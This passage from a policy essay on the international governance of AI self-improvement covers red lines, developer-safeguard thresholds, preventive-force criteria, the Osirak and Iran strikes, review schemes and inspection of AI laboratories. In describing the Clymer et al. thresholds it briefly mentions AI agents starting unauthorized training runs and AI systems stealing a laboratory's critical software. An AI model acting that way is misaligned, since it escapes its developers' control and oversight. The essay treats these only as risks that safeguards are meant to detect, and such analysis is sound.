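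The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but doesn't endorse any of them, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The example closest to an intelligence recursion would forbid developing AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Read strictly, this forbids any system that could improve itself if allowed to, even one under tight control, and several laboratories might be in violation. A looser reading would let a manager authorize everything a system does for a year with one signature, in which case the rule might not catch any laboratory.

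Another example criterion would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. The two OpenAI models that broke into every copy of Britain's hardest test network did so with their safeguards off. If such models can also disrupt real infrastructure, whether it would be legal to release them with safeguards on would depend on how well the safeguards work. A foreign government that wanted to find a violation could choose the test that made the safeguards look weakest.

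Governments have talked about red lines a good deal since the campaign began:

- In July 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to the research institute IISD, Secretary-General António Guterres made red lines one of his four priorities there. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* records that participants at a meeting on the subject still wanted a shared understanding of what a red line is.
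- In September, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reported, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for international agreement on them.
- Later that month, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that Washington rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).
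- In November, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

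In late November, the secretary-general asked for a framework within a year, meaning the next twelve months rather than by December 31. In early December, governments still had no general agreement on red lines for AI.

The Geneva forum is also a poor place to settle when one state may sabotage another's project. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the forum's purpose as exchanging experience and building common approaches. According to Telecom Live's *UN Resolution on AI Governance*, the resolution that created the forum covers only non-military uses of AI.

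Governments can agree on narrower limits. In 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. But that agreement covers how each government runs its own arsenal and gives neither a test for judging the other's AI laboratories.

### Safeguards as the test

A government could also judge a project by how carefully its developers run it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) observes that people who call for human approval of self-improving AI don't explain what would make that approval meaningful. The paper's proposals came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Its 13 authors include researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab as well as at Western institutions, which is some evidence that experts in rival countries can agree on what careless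 development looks like.

They describe two thresholds and the safeguards that developers should have before reaching each one.

A laboratory reaches Threshold One when losing its AI agents would hurt its productivity more than losing half its engineers and researchers. By then it should thoroughly understand how its systems are trained and tested, even if agents do most of that work. It should also be able to detect agents that badly misuse its computers, for example by starting unauthorized training runs.

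Threshold Two comes when AI agents could quickly improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year. The threshold applies only if they could do this with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By this point, a developer should be promptly telling its government about any potentially catastrophic risks. It should also have enough security to keep well-funded attackers and its own AI systems from stealing its critical software.

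If AI makes each researcher m times as productive, taking it away cuts output to 1/m of its current level, while dismissing half the staff cuts it to 1/2. Losing the AI is therefore worse if m is greater than 2. Ajeya Cotra's rough estimate of m for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was about 10. If that is anywhere near right, Anthropic has passed Threshold One.

But passing it would only mean that Anthropic should already have the first two safeguards, not that it was a violator. The main attraction of judging projects by their safeguards is that a developer can satisfy the criteria and still compete, whereas a strict limit on computing power or capability requires it to stop.

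Outsiders would struggle to check whether these criteria had been met. Clymer and colleagues want developers to report dangers to their home governments, so a Chinese laboratory could comply without telling Washington anything. They also propose no way to measure Threshold Two, because it depends on a forecast of whether rapid improvement will continue.

Clymer and colleagues' advice on security also conflicts with MAIM, which treats strong protection against rival states as a warning sign. A laboratory that followed the advice could therefore look more responsible to one observer and more threatening to another. Any published criteria would have to specify whether such protection counts as responsible or threatening before a developer could safely comply.

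Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". A government that used them to justify sabotage would go against that purpose and might make Chinese researchers less willing to help write the next version.

### General criteria for preventive force

Older criteria for preventive force don't depend on any particular technology. After the invasion of Iraq, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed a High-level Panel to reconsider collective security. Panel member Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, describes the concern behind its work in *When is it right to fight*. States were claiming a right to act against threats that were neither actual nor imminent, with each state "the sole judge of whether there is a real threat at all".

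The panel's report, *A more secure world* (2004), proposes five criteria that the Security Council should consider before authorizing force:

1. **Seriousness of threat:** the threatened harm is clear and serious enough to justify force.
2. **Proper purpose:** the main aim is to stop or avert that threat, whatever other motives exist.
3. **Last resort:** there are reasonable grounds to think that peaceful measures won't work.
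4. **Proportional means:** the force is the minimum necessary.
5. **Balance of consequences:** the action has a reasonable chance of success and is unlikely to make things worse than doing nothing.

The panel did not intend individual states to apply these criteria and attack on their own. According to Baxter's summary for the Global Policy Forum, the panel held that a state facing a threat that isn't imminent should take its evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refuses to authorize force, the state should try other measures and perhaps return to the military option later. The panel reasoned that a threat that isn't imminent leaves time for this, and that a right of preventive attack for one state would have to be a right for all.

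The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues* noted that Washington had hoped for a broader right of self-defense. A critic at the Hoover Institution accused the panel of "old-style Platonic idealism" for ignoring the incentives that move states. The criticism has some force, since a list of criteria won't stop a government that believes its survival is at stake. But the panel claimed less than the critic implies. It wrote that the criteria wouldn't produce agreement with "push-button predictability", and hoped they would help the Council agree and lead states to bypass it less often.

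A supporter of MAIM would object that an AI project might never reach a stage at which the danger was imminent and other states could still stop it, because it would look like ordinary research until it was too late. If so, the panel's argument about time fails. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion would take months to years, a government that detected one early would have time to show the Council its evidence.

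*Striking First* (Doyle 2008) allows a state more room to act alone. Michael Doyle, a political scientist who had worked for Annan at the UN, wanted standards for war and for "warlike measures short of war", which would include most sabotage. He thought the traditional rule of imminence was too strict for threats such as terrorists with nuclear weapons. But he rejected President George W. Bush's doctrine of acting early against whatever threats Washington perceived. In a talk the Carnegie Council published under the same title (2008), he called such subjective standards "an invitation to chaos" if every state adopted them. Columbia Law School's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book* points out that a doctrine like Bush's could have justified attacking the Soviet Union and China just before they got nuclear weapons.

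Doyle proposes four standards:

- **Lethality** is the harm to expect if nobody removes the threat.
- **Likelihood** is the chance that the harm will happen. He wants states to judge it mainly by behavior, such as open hostility, active preparations and a refusal to give guarantees, and not simply by a rival's power or form of government.
- **Legitimacy** means that the response is necessary, proportionate and carefully deliberated.
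- **Legality** covers both whether the threatening state has broken the law and how far the response would.

A Cato Institute review criticizes the four standards for lacking a procedure, but Doyle described one in his talk. He said an American president should take the evidence to Congress and then to the Security Council. If a permanent member vetoed a well-founded case, the president should ask Congress for a declaration of war, attempt diplomacy once more and then strike as narrowly as possible. A national commission and an international one should investigate afterwards.

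That procedure would rule out most covert sabotage, because a public debate in the Security Council would warn the target. It would suit a government that announced its demands and threatened sabotage if the rival refused, as deterrence also requires.

### A rival with an automated laboratory

Suppose a government learns from a reliable source that a rival's leading laboratory now leaves about 80 percent of its research to AI agents. It doesn't know what safeguards the laboratory has. The rival has threatened nobody and broken no treaty. The government's hackers could probably ruin the current training run and delay the project by six months, but nobody has yet asked the rival for an explanation or an inspection.

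| Question | High-level Panel | Doyle | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is the harm? | Seriousness of threat | Lethality | Disputed |
| How likely is it? | Seriousness of threat | Likelihood | Disputed |
| What is the aim? | Proper purpose | – | Unclear until the saboteur's later conduct shows it |
| Have other measures failed? | Last resort | Legitimacy | No, because nobody has tried them |
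| Is the response limited? | Proportional means | Legitimacy | A cyberattack is easier to defend than bombing |
| Will acting do more good than harm? | Balance of consequences | – | Disputed |
| Has the rival broken the law? | – | Legality | No |

On these facts, the government shouldn't sabotage the laboratory under either set of criteria. The government hasn't asked about the safeguards, so force would not be a last resort, and the rival has broken no law. People can agree on both points whatever they believe about superintelligence.

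The criteria about the size and likelihood of the harm help much less. Whether someone finds the threat serious depends on whether they expect automated research to end in human extinction or in better software. People who already disagree about that will also disagree about whether these criteria are met, and about the balance of consequences, which depends on the same estimates.

Doyle's advice to look at behavior helps if the worry is deliberate domination. The rival has shown no hostility, and running a laboratory isn't preparing an attack. The advice helps less if the worry is losing control of the AI, because nobody has to intend that. The relevant behavior would then be carelessness, such as ignoring warnings or refusing to discuss safeguards, and Clymer and colleagues' criteria describe that behavior much better than Doyle's advice does.

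Now suppose the government asks for an inspection and offers the same access to its own laboratory. The rival refuses, and the research speeds up. The rival may have something to hide, or it may only want to protect its trade secrets. Peaceful measures have now failed, or seem to have, so the government can reasonably argue that sabotage is a last resort. The general criteria help least in hard cases like this one, because the decision depends mostly on the disputed estimates.

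A specific rule could help third countries judge an accusation. If both states had accepted MIRI's limits and the rival's laboratory had secretly used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model, the rival would have broken a promise. Third countries could check the figure if inspectors or leaked records revealed it. They might still doubt that the model was dangerous, but they would have a reason to take the accusation seriously even if they didn't trust the accuser's fears. The accusing government would still have to show that sabotage was proportionate and likely to do more good than harm.

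### Whether the author is bound too

Criteria that apply only to other countries can still warn a rival and let outsiders check an accusation, but they give the rival no reason other than fear to accept them.

Countries sometimes accept unequal rules. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, although it lets five of them keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to get any. The others accepted this partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work toward disarmament. India refused to join and called the treaty discriminatory. A country that wrote AI criteria might likewise persuade others to exempt it if it offered them enough in return. But the exemption would cover the most advanced laboratories, where a loss of control may be most likely.

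Even a limit that applies equally to everyone can favor whoever wrote it. MIRI's draft would stop new large training runs but leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. A Chinese negotiator might instead think the draft preserves that lead, since the country with the best models on the day of the freeze would keep them. Both governments already know roughly who is ahead, so each can work out whom a proposed limit would help.

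Powerful states have been reluctant to accept even general criteria. The High-level Panel wanted the Security Council and the General Assembly to adopt its five criteria in declaratory resolutions, and individual states to subscribe to them. At the 2005 World Summit, governments declared the UN Charter sufficient and did not adopt the criteria.

A government can bind itself to criteria without waiting for a treaty. Before it accuses anyone, the US government could publish the criteria it would use against a Chinese laboratory and let independent evaluators apply them to OpenAI and Anthropic. If either company failed, other governments could see whether the US government made the company change its practices or changed the criteria instead.

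## Authorization and review by other states

A government that publishes its criteria and applies them to its own companies still decides for itself whether a rival has broken them. This conflicts with an old legal maxim that no one should judge their own case. A judge who owns shares in a company can't hear a lawsuit against it, even if the shares wouldn't affect the ruling, because the losing side would have good reason to distrust the verdict. A government deciding whether to sabotage a competitor's AI laboratory has a much larger stake in the decision than a judge with a few shares.

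The maxim assumes that somebody else can judge. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that anyone may punish wrongdoers where people have no common authority over them, a condition he called the state of nature. He conceded that people are too partial to themselves to do this fairly, and saw government as the remedy because it gives both sides the same judge. Until they share a judge, each person must decide whether a wrong justifies fighting, and will answer to God for the decision. Locke thought the rulers of independent states were still in this position toward one another.

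A saboteur could cite Locke's argument, which permits private judgement only because there is no common judge. That argument doesn't cover a state that has a common judge available and avoids it. It also applies to every state, so if the United States may judge Chinese laboratories because no authority stands above both countries, China may judge American ones too.

### The UN Charter and the veto

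On paper, the UN Charter provides a common judge. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against another state, but the Security Council can authorize force, and Article 51 lets a state defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council takes the necessary measures. The defender must report to the Council immediately. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* explains that the United States and other countries also accept self-defense against an imminent attack, but the US government has never adopted a legal theory of preventive self-defense. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that a state that uses force bears the burden of justifying it.

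Bombing a data center would clearly be a use of force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Governments disagree about whether a cyberattack that only ruins a training run also counts, and many judge this by how closely its effects resemble those of a physical attack. Such a cyberattack might therefore fall outside Article 2(4), although it could still break the rule against interfering in another state's affairs. Article 2(4) also covers threats, so an open threat to bomb data centers could violate it even if nobody carried it out. This is a problem for a deterrence strategy that relies on such threats.

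The Council could in principle do everything that supporters of sabotage want. If it decided that an AI project threatened international peace, it could order the host country to admit inspectors, impose sanctions or authorize other states to disable the project. It would need nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The permanent members are the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, so the likeliest saboteurs and targets can both block it:

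| Saboteur | Target | What the Council could do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Nothing that either country opposes |
| China | United States | Nothing that either country opposes |
| United States | A country without a veto | Authorize the sabotage if China and Russia allow it, but not condemn it against an American veto |
| A country without a veto | Another country without a veto | Authorize or condemn the sabotage if no permanent member objects |

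The Charter does apply the maxim against judging one's own cause to some Security Council votes. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle the dispute peacefully, but it may vote, and use any veto it has, when the Council considers sanctions or force.

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, cite the political scientist Inis Claude's comparison of the veto to an electrical fuse, which cuts the Council off when great powers clash. Without the veto, nine countries could authorize an attack on a nuclear power's laboratories and so start the kind of war that the Council exists to prevent. But the veto does not stop China or the United States from attacking without authorization.

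### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government said Iraq intended to make plutonium for bombs there. It also said it had to act before the reactor started, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel told the Security Council it had acted in self-defense.

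The attacker struck before the weapon existed. It inferred the danger from what the facility could eventually produce, and it believed that a later attack would have worse consequences. MAIM's supporters reason in a similar way.

The UN Security Council heard from Sigvard Eklund, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had been checking Iraq's declared nuclear work. Twelve days after the raid, the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487* (1981), which condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called it a serious threat to the whole inspection system. Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, which the IAEA said had gone satisfactorily. Israel had not joined the treaty, and the Council asked it to open its nuclear facilities to inspectors. The Council also declared Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress".

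The United States voted for the resolution although Israel was its ally. According to Just Security, the United States saw no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and held that a state's capacity to destroy another was not enough to justify force. If governments applied that principle to AI, they could not justify bombing a laboratory merely because its next model might give its owners overwhelming power.

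The resolution contained no sanctions and no deadline. The United States delayed delivery of some fighter aircraft to Israel that summer, then released them. In November, the UN General Assembly noted "with concern" in Resolution 36/27 that Israel had refused to comply with the earlier resolution. Israel has never paid Iraq compensation or opened its main nuclear site to IAEA inspectors.

Historians still disagree about whether the raid prevented an Iraqi bomb. Some think it persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit to building one, and others think it bought valuable time. After the raid, Iraq built a larger and more secret program, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during that war, later thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981. The secret program also showed a limit of the IAEA's 1981 assurance, since the agency's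 inspectors could vouch only for what Iraq had declared.

The Council condemned the raid as illegal within two weeks, which it could do without knowing what Iraq would have done later. But it assigned nobody to check Israel's forecast once better evidence was available.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Inspectors had given Iraq a mostly favorable report before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. Their findings on Iran were much more ambiguous, so both the attackers and their critics could cite them.

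On June 9, 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the agency could not assure the world that Iran's nuclear program was exclusively peaceful. UN News (2025) reported that Iran had not credibly explained man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, which the agency connected to a program that had operated until the early 2000s. Iran also had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) estimates that Iran could have produced weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week and built warheads in perhaps six months. The association, which opposed the attacks, adds that there was no evidence Iran was building a weapon.

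Israel attacked on June 13, the day inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment site at Esfahan. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22 and told the Council five days later that it had acted in collective self-defense of Israel. Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran* called the letter "legal lipstick" in its subtitle. The Council held meetings but took no action. According to the United Nations, Grossi warned the Council that attacks on nuclear facilities "should never take place". According to the IAEA, he also cited its resolutions under which an attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the Charter's principles. But his inspectors had been unable to determine whether Iran's facilities were peaceful. The *EU Statement at special IAEA Board of Governors meeting on Iran* (2025) expressed concern about both a spiral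 of violence and Iran's nuclear program.

By early 2026 the inspectors knew less than before the bombing. Iran had ended an agreement on restoring their access, and the IAEA (2026) warned on January 29 that without access it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Iranian and American negotiators met three times in February. After the third round, on February 26, the Omani mediator said a deal was "within our reach", and technical talks were due within days. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Grossi said on March 2 that the IAEA saw no structured program to make nuclear weapons, and the next day he told CNN that Iran had not been days or weeks from a bomb.

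In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), the United States gave the Council several justifications. It said Iran had greatly expanded missile production to shield an effort to rebuild its nuclear program, and that diplomacy had failed because Iran would not negotiate in good faith. It also argued that any judgement of the threat's imminence had to account for Iran's conduct since 1979. The two-page letter cited no evidence about the nuclear program's current state.

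The United States also described its attack as part of an armed conflict that was already underway, an argument that the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* sets out at more length. Just Security replies that the existence of a conflict doesn't show that it was lawful to start the fighting, or to restart it after a ceasefire. The US argument would permit even more in cyberspace, where China and the United States constantly break into each other's networks. Either could call this an ongoing conflict and claim that another attack needed no separate justification.

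In March the Council passed a resolution condemning Iran's "egregious attacks" on neighboring countries. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) records 13 votes in favor, with China and Russia abstaining, and the defeat of a separate Russian draft. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the two countries abstained because the text did not mention the American and Israeli attacks. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) notes that vetoes also blocked resolutions to end the war. The Council could condemn Iran, which has no veto, but it did not rule on whether the United States had been right to attack it.

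Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid taking part in a war they considered illegal.

The fighting settled little about Iran's nuclear program. After three months, the IAEA reported no major change in its assessment, according to Reuters' *IAEA finds little change in Iran nuclear program after war* (2026). Washington and Tehran reached an interim agreement in June, but Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) described an immediate dispute over it: IAEA head Rafael Grossi expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, while Iran said they could come only after a final deal.

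In September, for the first time in 20 years, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to comply with its nuclear obligations. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) called the referral largely symbolic, since China and Russia can veto any penalty. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reported that in the same month both countries vetoed an American plan to let UN experts keep monitoring sanctions on Iran.

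Governments had tried to make those sanctions veto-proof. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, if a party complained that Iran was breaking its promises, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore only bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025. Yet Russia told the Council in March 2026 that the sanctions had legally expired, according to a United Nations transcript. Negotiators could write the same mechanism into an AI agreement, but Iran's case suggests that a permanent member might refuse to recognize the result.

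As of early December 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on November 19 that the attacks had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. But nobody outside Iran could account for the highly enriched uranium, and the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at an undamaged power station. On December 7, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (Press TV, 2026), from Iranian state media, quoted the country's nuclear chief as saying that no inspectors were in Iran and that he expected Iranian engineers to rebuild the damaged installations.

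Defenders of the strikes on Iran can point to the delay caused by ruining its plants, but the strikes also led to the loss of inspections, the best source of evidence about whether Iran would use that time to build a bomb. A government that sabotages an AI laboratory where inspectors are working should expect a similar loss, because the victim may blame the inspectors for helping the saboteur choose its target.

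### Buchanan and Keohane's proposal

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, published their proposal the year after the invasion of Iraq. They wanted to permit some preventive force while protecting weak countries from unjustified attacks. Banta (2018) counts it, with Michael Doyle's work, among the most sophisticated proposals for preventive war that start from the equal worth of all people. It would work as follows:

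1. A state that wants to use preventive force makes a contract with a diverse group of other states, accepting the conditions below.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council before acting, and agrees that an impartial body will evaluate the action afterwards.
3. If the Council authorizes the action and the state carries it out, the impartial body checks whether the original claims were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
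4. If the case was false or the force excessive, the attacker pays a penalty. If the case was sound, the states that opposed it can face penalties instead.
5. If the Council blocks the action, the state can take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own requirements for evidence beforehand and review afterwards.

Buchanan and Keohane make the unusual proposal to penalize states that oppose a well-founded case for using force. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can now veto such a case with little consequence, and they want it held accountable for the danger it chose to leave alone. They also want states that use force to do more than Article 51 of the UN Charter requires, since under that article a state reports on its own use of force and faces no stated consequence for a false report.

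The proposal addresses two obvious ways an attacker could escape a penalty. A powerful attacker might refuse to pay, so it could place assets in escrow before acting. Iran and the United States used escrow in the 1981 settlement that ended their hostage crisis. An attacker with a veto on the Security Council might also block the review. The Council could prevent this by agreeing beforehand to treat votes on the reviewers, their report and any penalties as procedural, because procedural decisions need nine votes and are not subject to veto. The attacker would have to accept that arrangement while it still had something to gain from authorization.

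The earlier threshold formula shows what a penalty could do. If a government loses an additional P for attacking a harmless project, it should act only when

p > (K + F + P) / (sH + F + P)

For the government with little to fear from retaliation, K and F were both 3, sH was 50 and the threshold was 11 percent. If P is 22, its threshold rises to 28/75, or 37 percent, so it would leave alone the flagged project with a 32 percent chance of being dangerous. Its threshold would have been the same if it had counted the victim's losses as its own. A penalty can therefore make even a selfish government act as if it cared about the people it might harm by mistake.

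*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a moral critique, disputes the premise that preventive force is sometimes justified. The usual objection is that the target hasn't attacked anyone yet. Buchanan and Keohane respond by citing the criminal law of conspiracy, which allows punishment before the planned crime takes place. But conspirators must intend the crime, so the comparison fits a government secretly planning to dominate its rivals much better than a company that carelessly builds a system it can't control.

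### Applying the proposal to AI

A public hearing, as under Doyle's procedure, would warn the target and give it time to copy its models to another site and repair the flaws the saboteur meant to exploit. A closed hearing of the Security Council wouldn't help much if the target were a permanent member, because it would be present. The accuser could instead show its evidence to a small panel of other countries, but it would have to trust every one of them with its sources.

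A government could also commit to its case in advance without revealing it. It would publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file containing its evidence. Nobody could reconstruct the file from the string, but if the government later released the file, anyone could repeat the calculation and confirm that the file was unchanged. The government would have to register only one version, or it could prepare several and later release whichever looked best. This would stop officials from inventing reasons after an attack, as they could have done for the *Letter dated 10 March 2026*, but it wouldn't give anyone a chance to object beforehand.

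The Security Council's pace in past crises would be fast enough for a recursion lasting a year. The Council condemned the Osirak raid in 12 days. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council authorized force in almost four months, which included several rounds of sanctions and diplomacy. For a recursion lasting weeks, it would have to agree on the rules before a crisis, but its members have disagreed about Iran's nuclear program for two decades.

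Deniable sabotage is a harder problem because the proposal depends on a state coming forward and accepting review. A covert saboteur won't do that, and the victim may also keep quiet to hide a weakness from its rivals or investors. States could agree to impose the highest penalty automatically on anyone caught carrying out undeclared sabotage, to make secrecy riskier. They would still need to prove who did it, and the suspect could deny everything and might hold a veto.

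Reviewers of a sabotaged AI project would also struggle to reach a verdict. They could check some of the accuser's factual claims, such as how many chips the laboratory had or whether AI agents were running its experiments, but they couldn't observe what the project would have become. Suppose they can identify a harmless project as harmless only a quarter of the time, and otherwise return no verdict. The expected penalty then falls from 22 to 5.5, and the government's threshold for attacking falls from 37 to about 20 percent, so it would attack the project with a 32 percent chance of being dangerous. Restoring the original threshold would require a penalty of 88. Few governments would put that much in escrow when reviewers often can't tell whether a project was harmless.

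Penalties for the states that blocked action would come too late, just as retaliation would, if the builder went on to gain a strategic monopoly or lose control. They would work only when sabotage went ahead despite those states' objections and later evidence supported the decision to sabotage.

The fallback to democracies would be most problematic in a contest between the United States and China. The United States would almost certainly lead the coalition, and many other members would depend on it for defense, intelligence and access to AI. Some might also belong to Amodei's entente, which is meant to keep the democracies ahead. An American request to sabotage a Chinese laboratory would therefore go to countries that expected to benefit. China would have no comparable body to ask for action against an American laboratory.

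Democratic checks would still make it harder for the coalition's members to hide a weak case from the public. Spain's refusal to help in the war with Iran shows that allies don't always comply. But Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became skeptical of a democratic coalition, partly because China and Russia would see it as a hostile alliance. If Beijing set up a coalition of friendly governments to authorize sabotage against San Francisco, many Americans would think their own allies' approval counted for more simply because those allies were democracies, so an approval that convinces one side can't settle the matter for the other.

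### Middle powers as judges

Most countries have no prospect of building superintelligence first but would suffer if somebody else built it badly or used it to dominate them. These include middle powers such as Canada, Japan and Brazil, which have influence but can't match the United States or China. In the earlier comparison, the superpower judged its own project kindly because it stood to gain if the project succeeded. A middle power has little such gain to expect, so it has better reason to judge an American and a Chinese project by the same standard.

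Other states would not be neutral. Japan would probably fear a Chinese monopoly more than an American one, and other countries would fear an American one more. But a panel could balance those biases, for instance by letting each superpower choose some members and requiring support from both groups to approve sabotage.

The members would also need their own evidence. If seven countries each have a 70 percent chance of judging a project correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 87 percent of the time. If all seven rely on the same American briefing, the vote is no more reliable than the briefing. Middle powers that wanted to judge well would have to pay for their own technical experts and intelligence, or share the cost.

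Some proposals would give these countries power as well as a vote. A few advocates want middle powers to form a coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. They think this is better than siding with a superpower and hoping that it still respects its allies' independence once it no longer needs them.

The coalition's most promising source of power is the chip industry. MIRI argues that an agreement to halt superintelligence could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of those chips and the memory they need. These suppliers could refuse to sell to any state that sabotaged a foreign laboratory without authorization or refused an inspection,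 which would be a more painful penalty than Resolution 487.

Forethought, a research organization, considers how middle powers could keep leverage over the United States if it leads in AI. It advises them to build industries that advanced AI will need, such as robots, batteries and semiconductors, rather than attempt frontier AI themselves. It also wants them to secure a superintelligence that refuses to crush them. It mentions putting American data centers somewhere easy to attack, such as in space, so that the United States could not safely break its promises. This would let more countries sabotage a project but would not give them a shared way to decide when they should.

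The main objection to all these plans is that a superpower can deal with the members one at a time. The United States could offer one country better access to its models and threaten another with tariffs until the coalition fell apart. Supporters suggest heavy penalties for leaving, but a country would have to fear those penalties more than it feared the United States. The chip trade is a discouraging precedent, because the Netherlands and Japan have already restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China under American pressure. The United States, which leads in frontier AI, has so far used its allies' control over this equipment against a rival and has not had it used against itself.

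### When a review can't stop the strongest state

A skeptic would say that a review which can't stop the strongest state only helps it justify its choice, so the target has no reason to respect the review. The state can call the sabotage legitimate if other governments approve, and if they refuse, it can go ahead anyway and say that they were cowardly or badly informed. The United States did roughly this over Iraq in 2003, when it gave up on a second UN resolution and invaded.

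The best reply is that refusal can make the action more expensive. Buchanan and Keohane point out that other countries paid about 80 percent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorized. When they wrote, the United States was paying more than 80 percent of the cost of the Iraq war, which the Council had not authorized. Allies can also withhold bases, as some did over Iran. A government that expects to need help therefore has to care about the verdict, even if nobody can veto its decision.

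This reply is weaker for cyberattacks, which are probably the kind of sabotage governments would try first. A cyberattack doesn't need foreign bases or a coalition to pay for it, and the capability is becoming cheaper. Other countries would have to use penalties unrelated to the attack, such as withholding chips, trade or cooperation on something else the saboteur wants. They are more likely to do that if they have agreed on the penalty beforehand and don't have to organize it while the strongest state is pressing them to stay out.

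In the 1980s, Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice over sabotage. The CIA had secretly mined Nicaraguan harbors in early 1984, damaging ships from several countries. The court ruled in 1986 that the mining and American support for Nicaraguan rebels were illegal, and that the United States owed compensation. The United States, which had already withdrawn from the case, then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991 after a change of government.

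But the mining had stopped long before the verdict. American newspapers revealed the CIA's role in April 1984, and within days the Senate voted 84 to 12 against spending money on mining Nicaraguan waters. The resolution wasn't binding, but many senators from the president's own party supported it, some of them angry that the CIA had not properly informed them. Later that year Congress cut off military aid to the rebels. Once American legislators knew about the mining, they had a power to stop it that other states lacked.

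## Inspection, joint shutdown and restraint in place of unilateral judgement

The Security Council and the reviewers in Buchanan and Keohane's scheme would check a judgement that one government had already made. Some other proposals would have rivals judge a project together before anyone acted, and others would make each state secure enough that it didn't have to judge the project at all.

### Inspectors and AI verifiers

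MAIM includes a route to shared judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades. They expect that states wanting the benefits of more capable AI will open their projects to checks, so that rivals have less reason to sabotage them. These are the main ways to share the judgement:

| Arrangement | What a rival would learn | Who must trust whom | How mature it is in late 2026 |
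|---|---|---|---|
| Declared facilities | Where the large data centers are and how many chips they hold | The rival must trust that the list is complete | Long established for nuclear sites |
| Human inspection | What the chips are doing, and probably some trade secrets | The owner must trust the inspectors not to pass on what they see | METR has worked inside Anthropic, at the company's invitation |
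| AI verifiers | Whether the owner is keeping to declared limits, and ideally nothing else | The owner must trust the verifier not to leak, and the rival must trust that nobody has rigged it | Speculative |
| Joint off-switch | Possibly nothing | Each state must trust the others not to use it for their own advantage | Little more than a name |

The American and Chinese announcements after their 2026 talks mention none of these arrangements.

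Hendrycks and colleagues compare the openness they want to the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check that nobody was preparing an attack. An aircraft can photograph a data center but can't show what the chips inside are doing. An inspector with access to the computer logs could tell a training run from a service answering customers' questions, and this would protect many ordinary companies from sabotage. To find out how much of the research was directed by AI agents, the inspector would also have to read the laboratory's code and internal messages, which are among its most valuable secrets.

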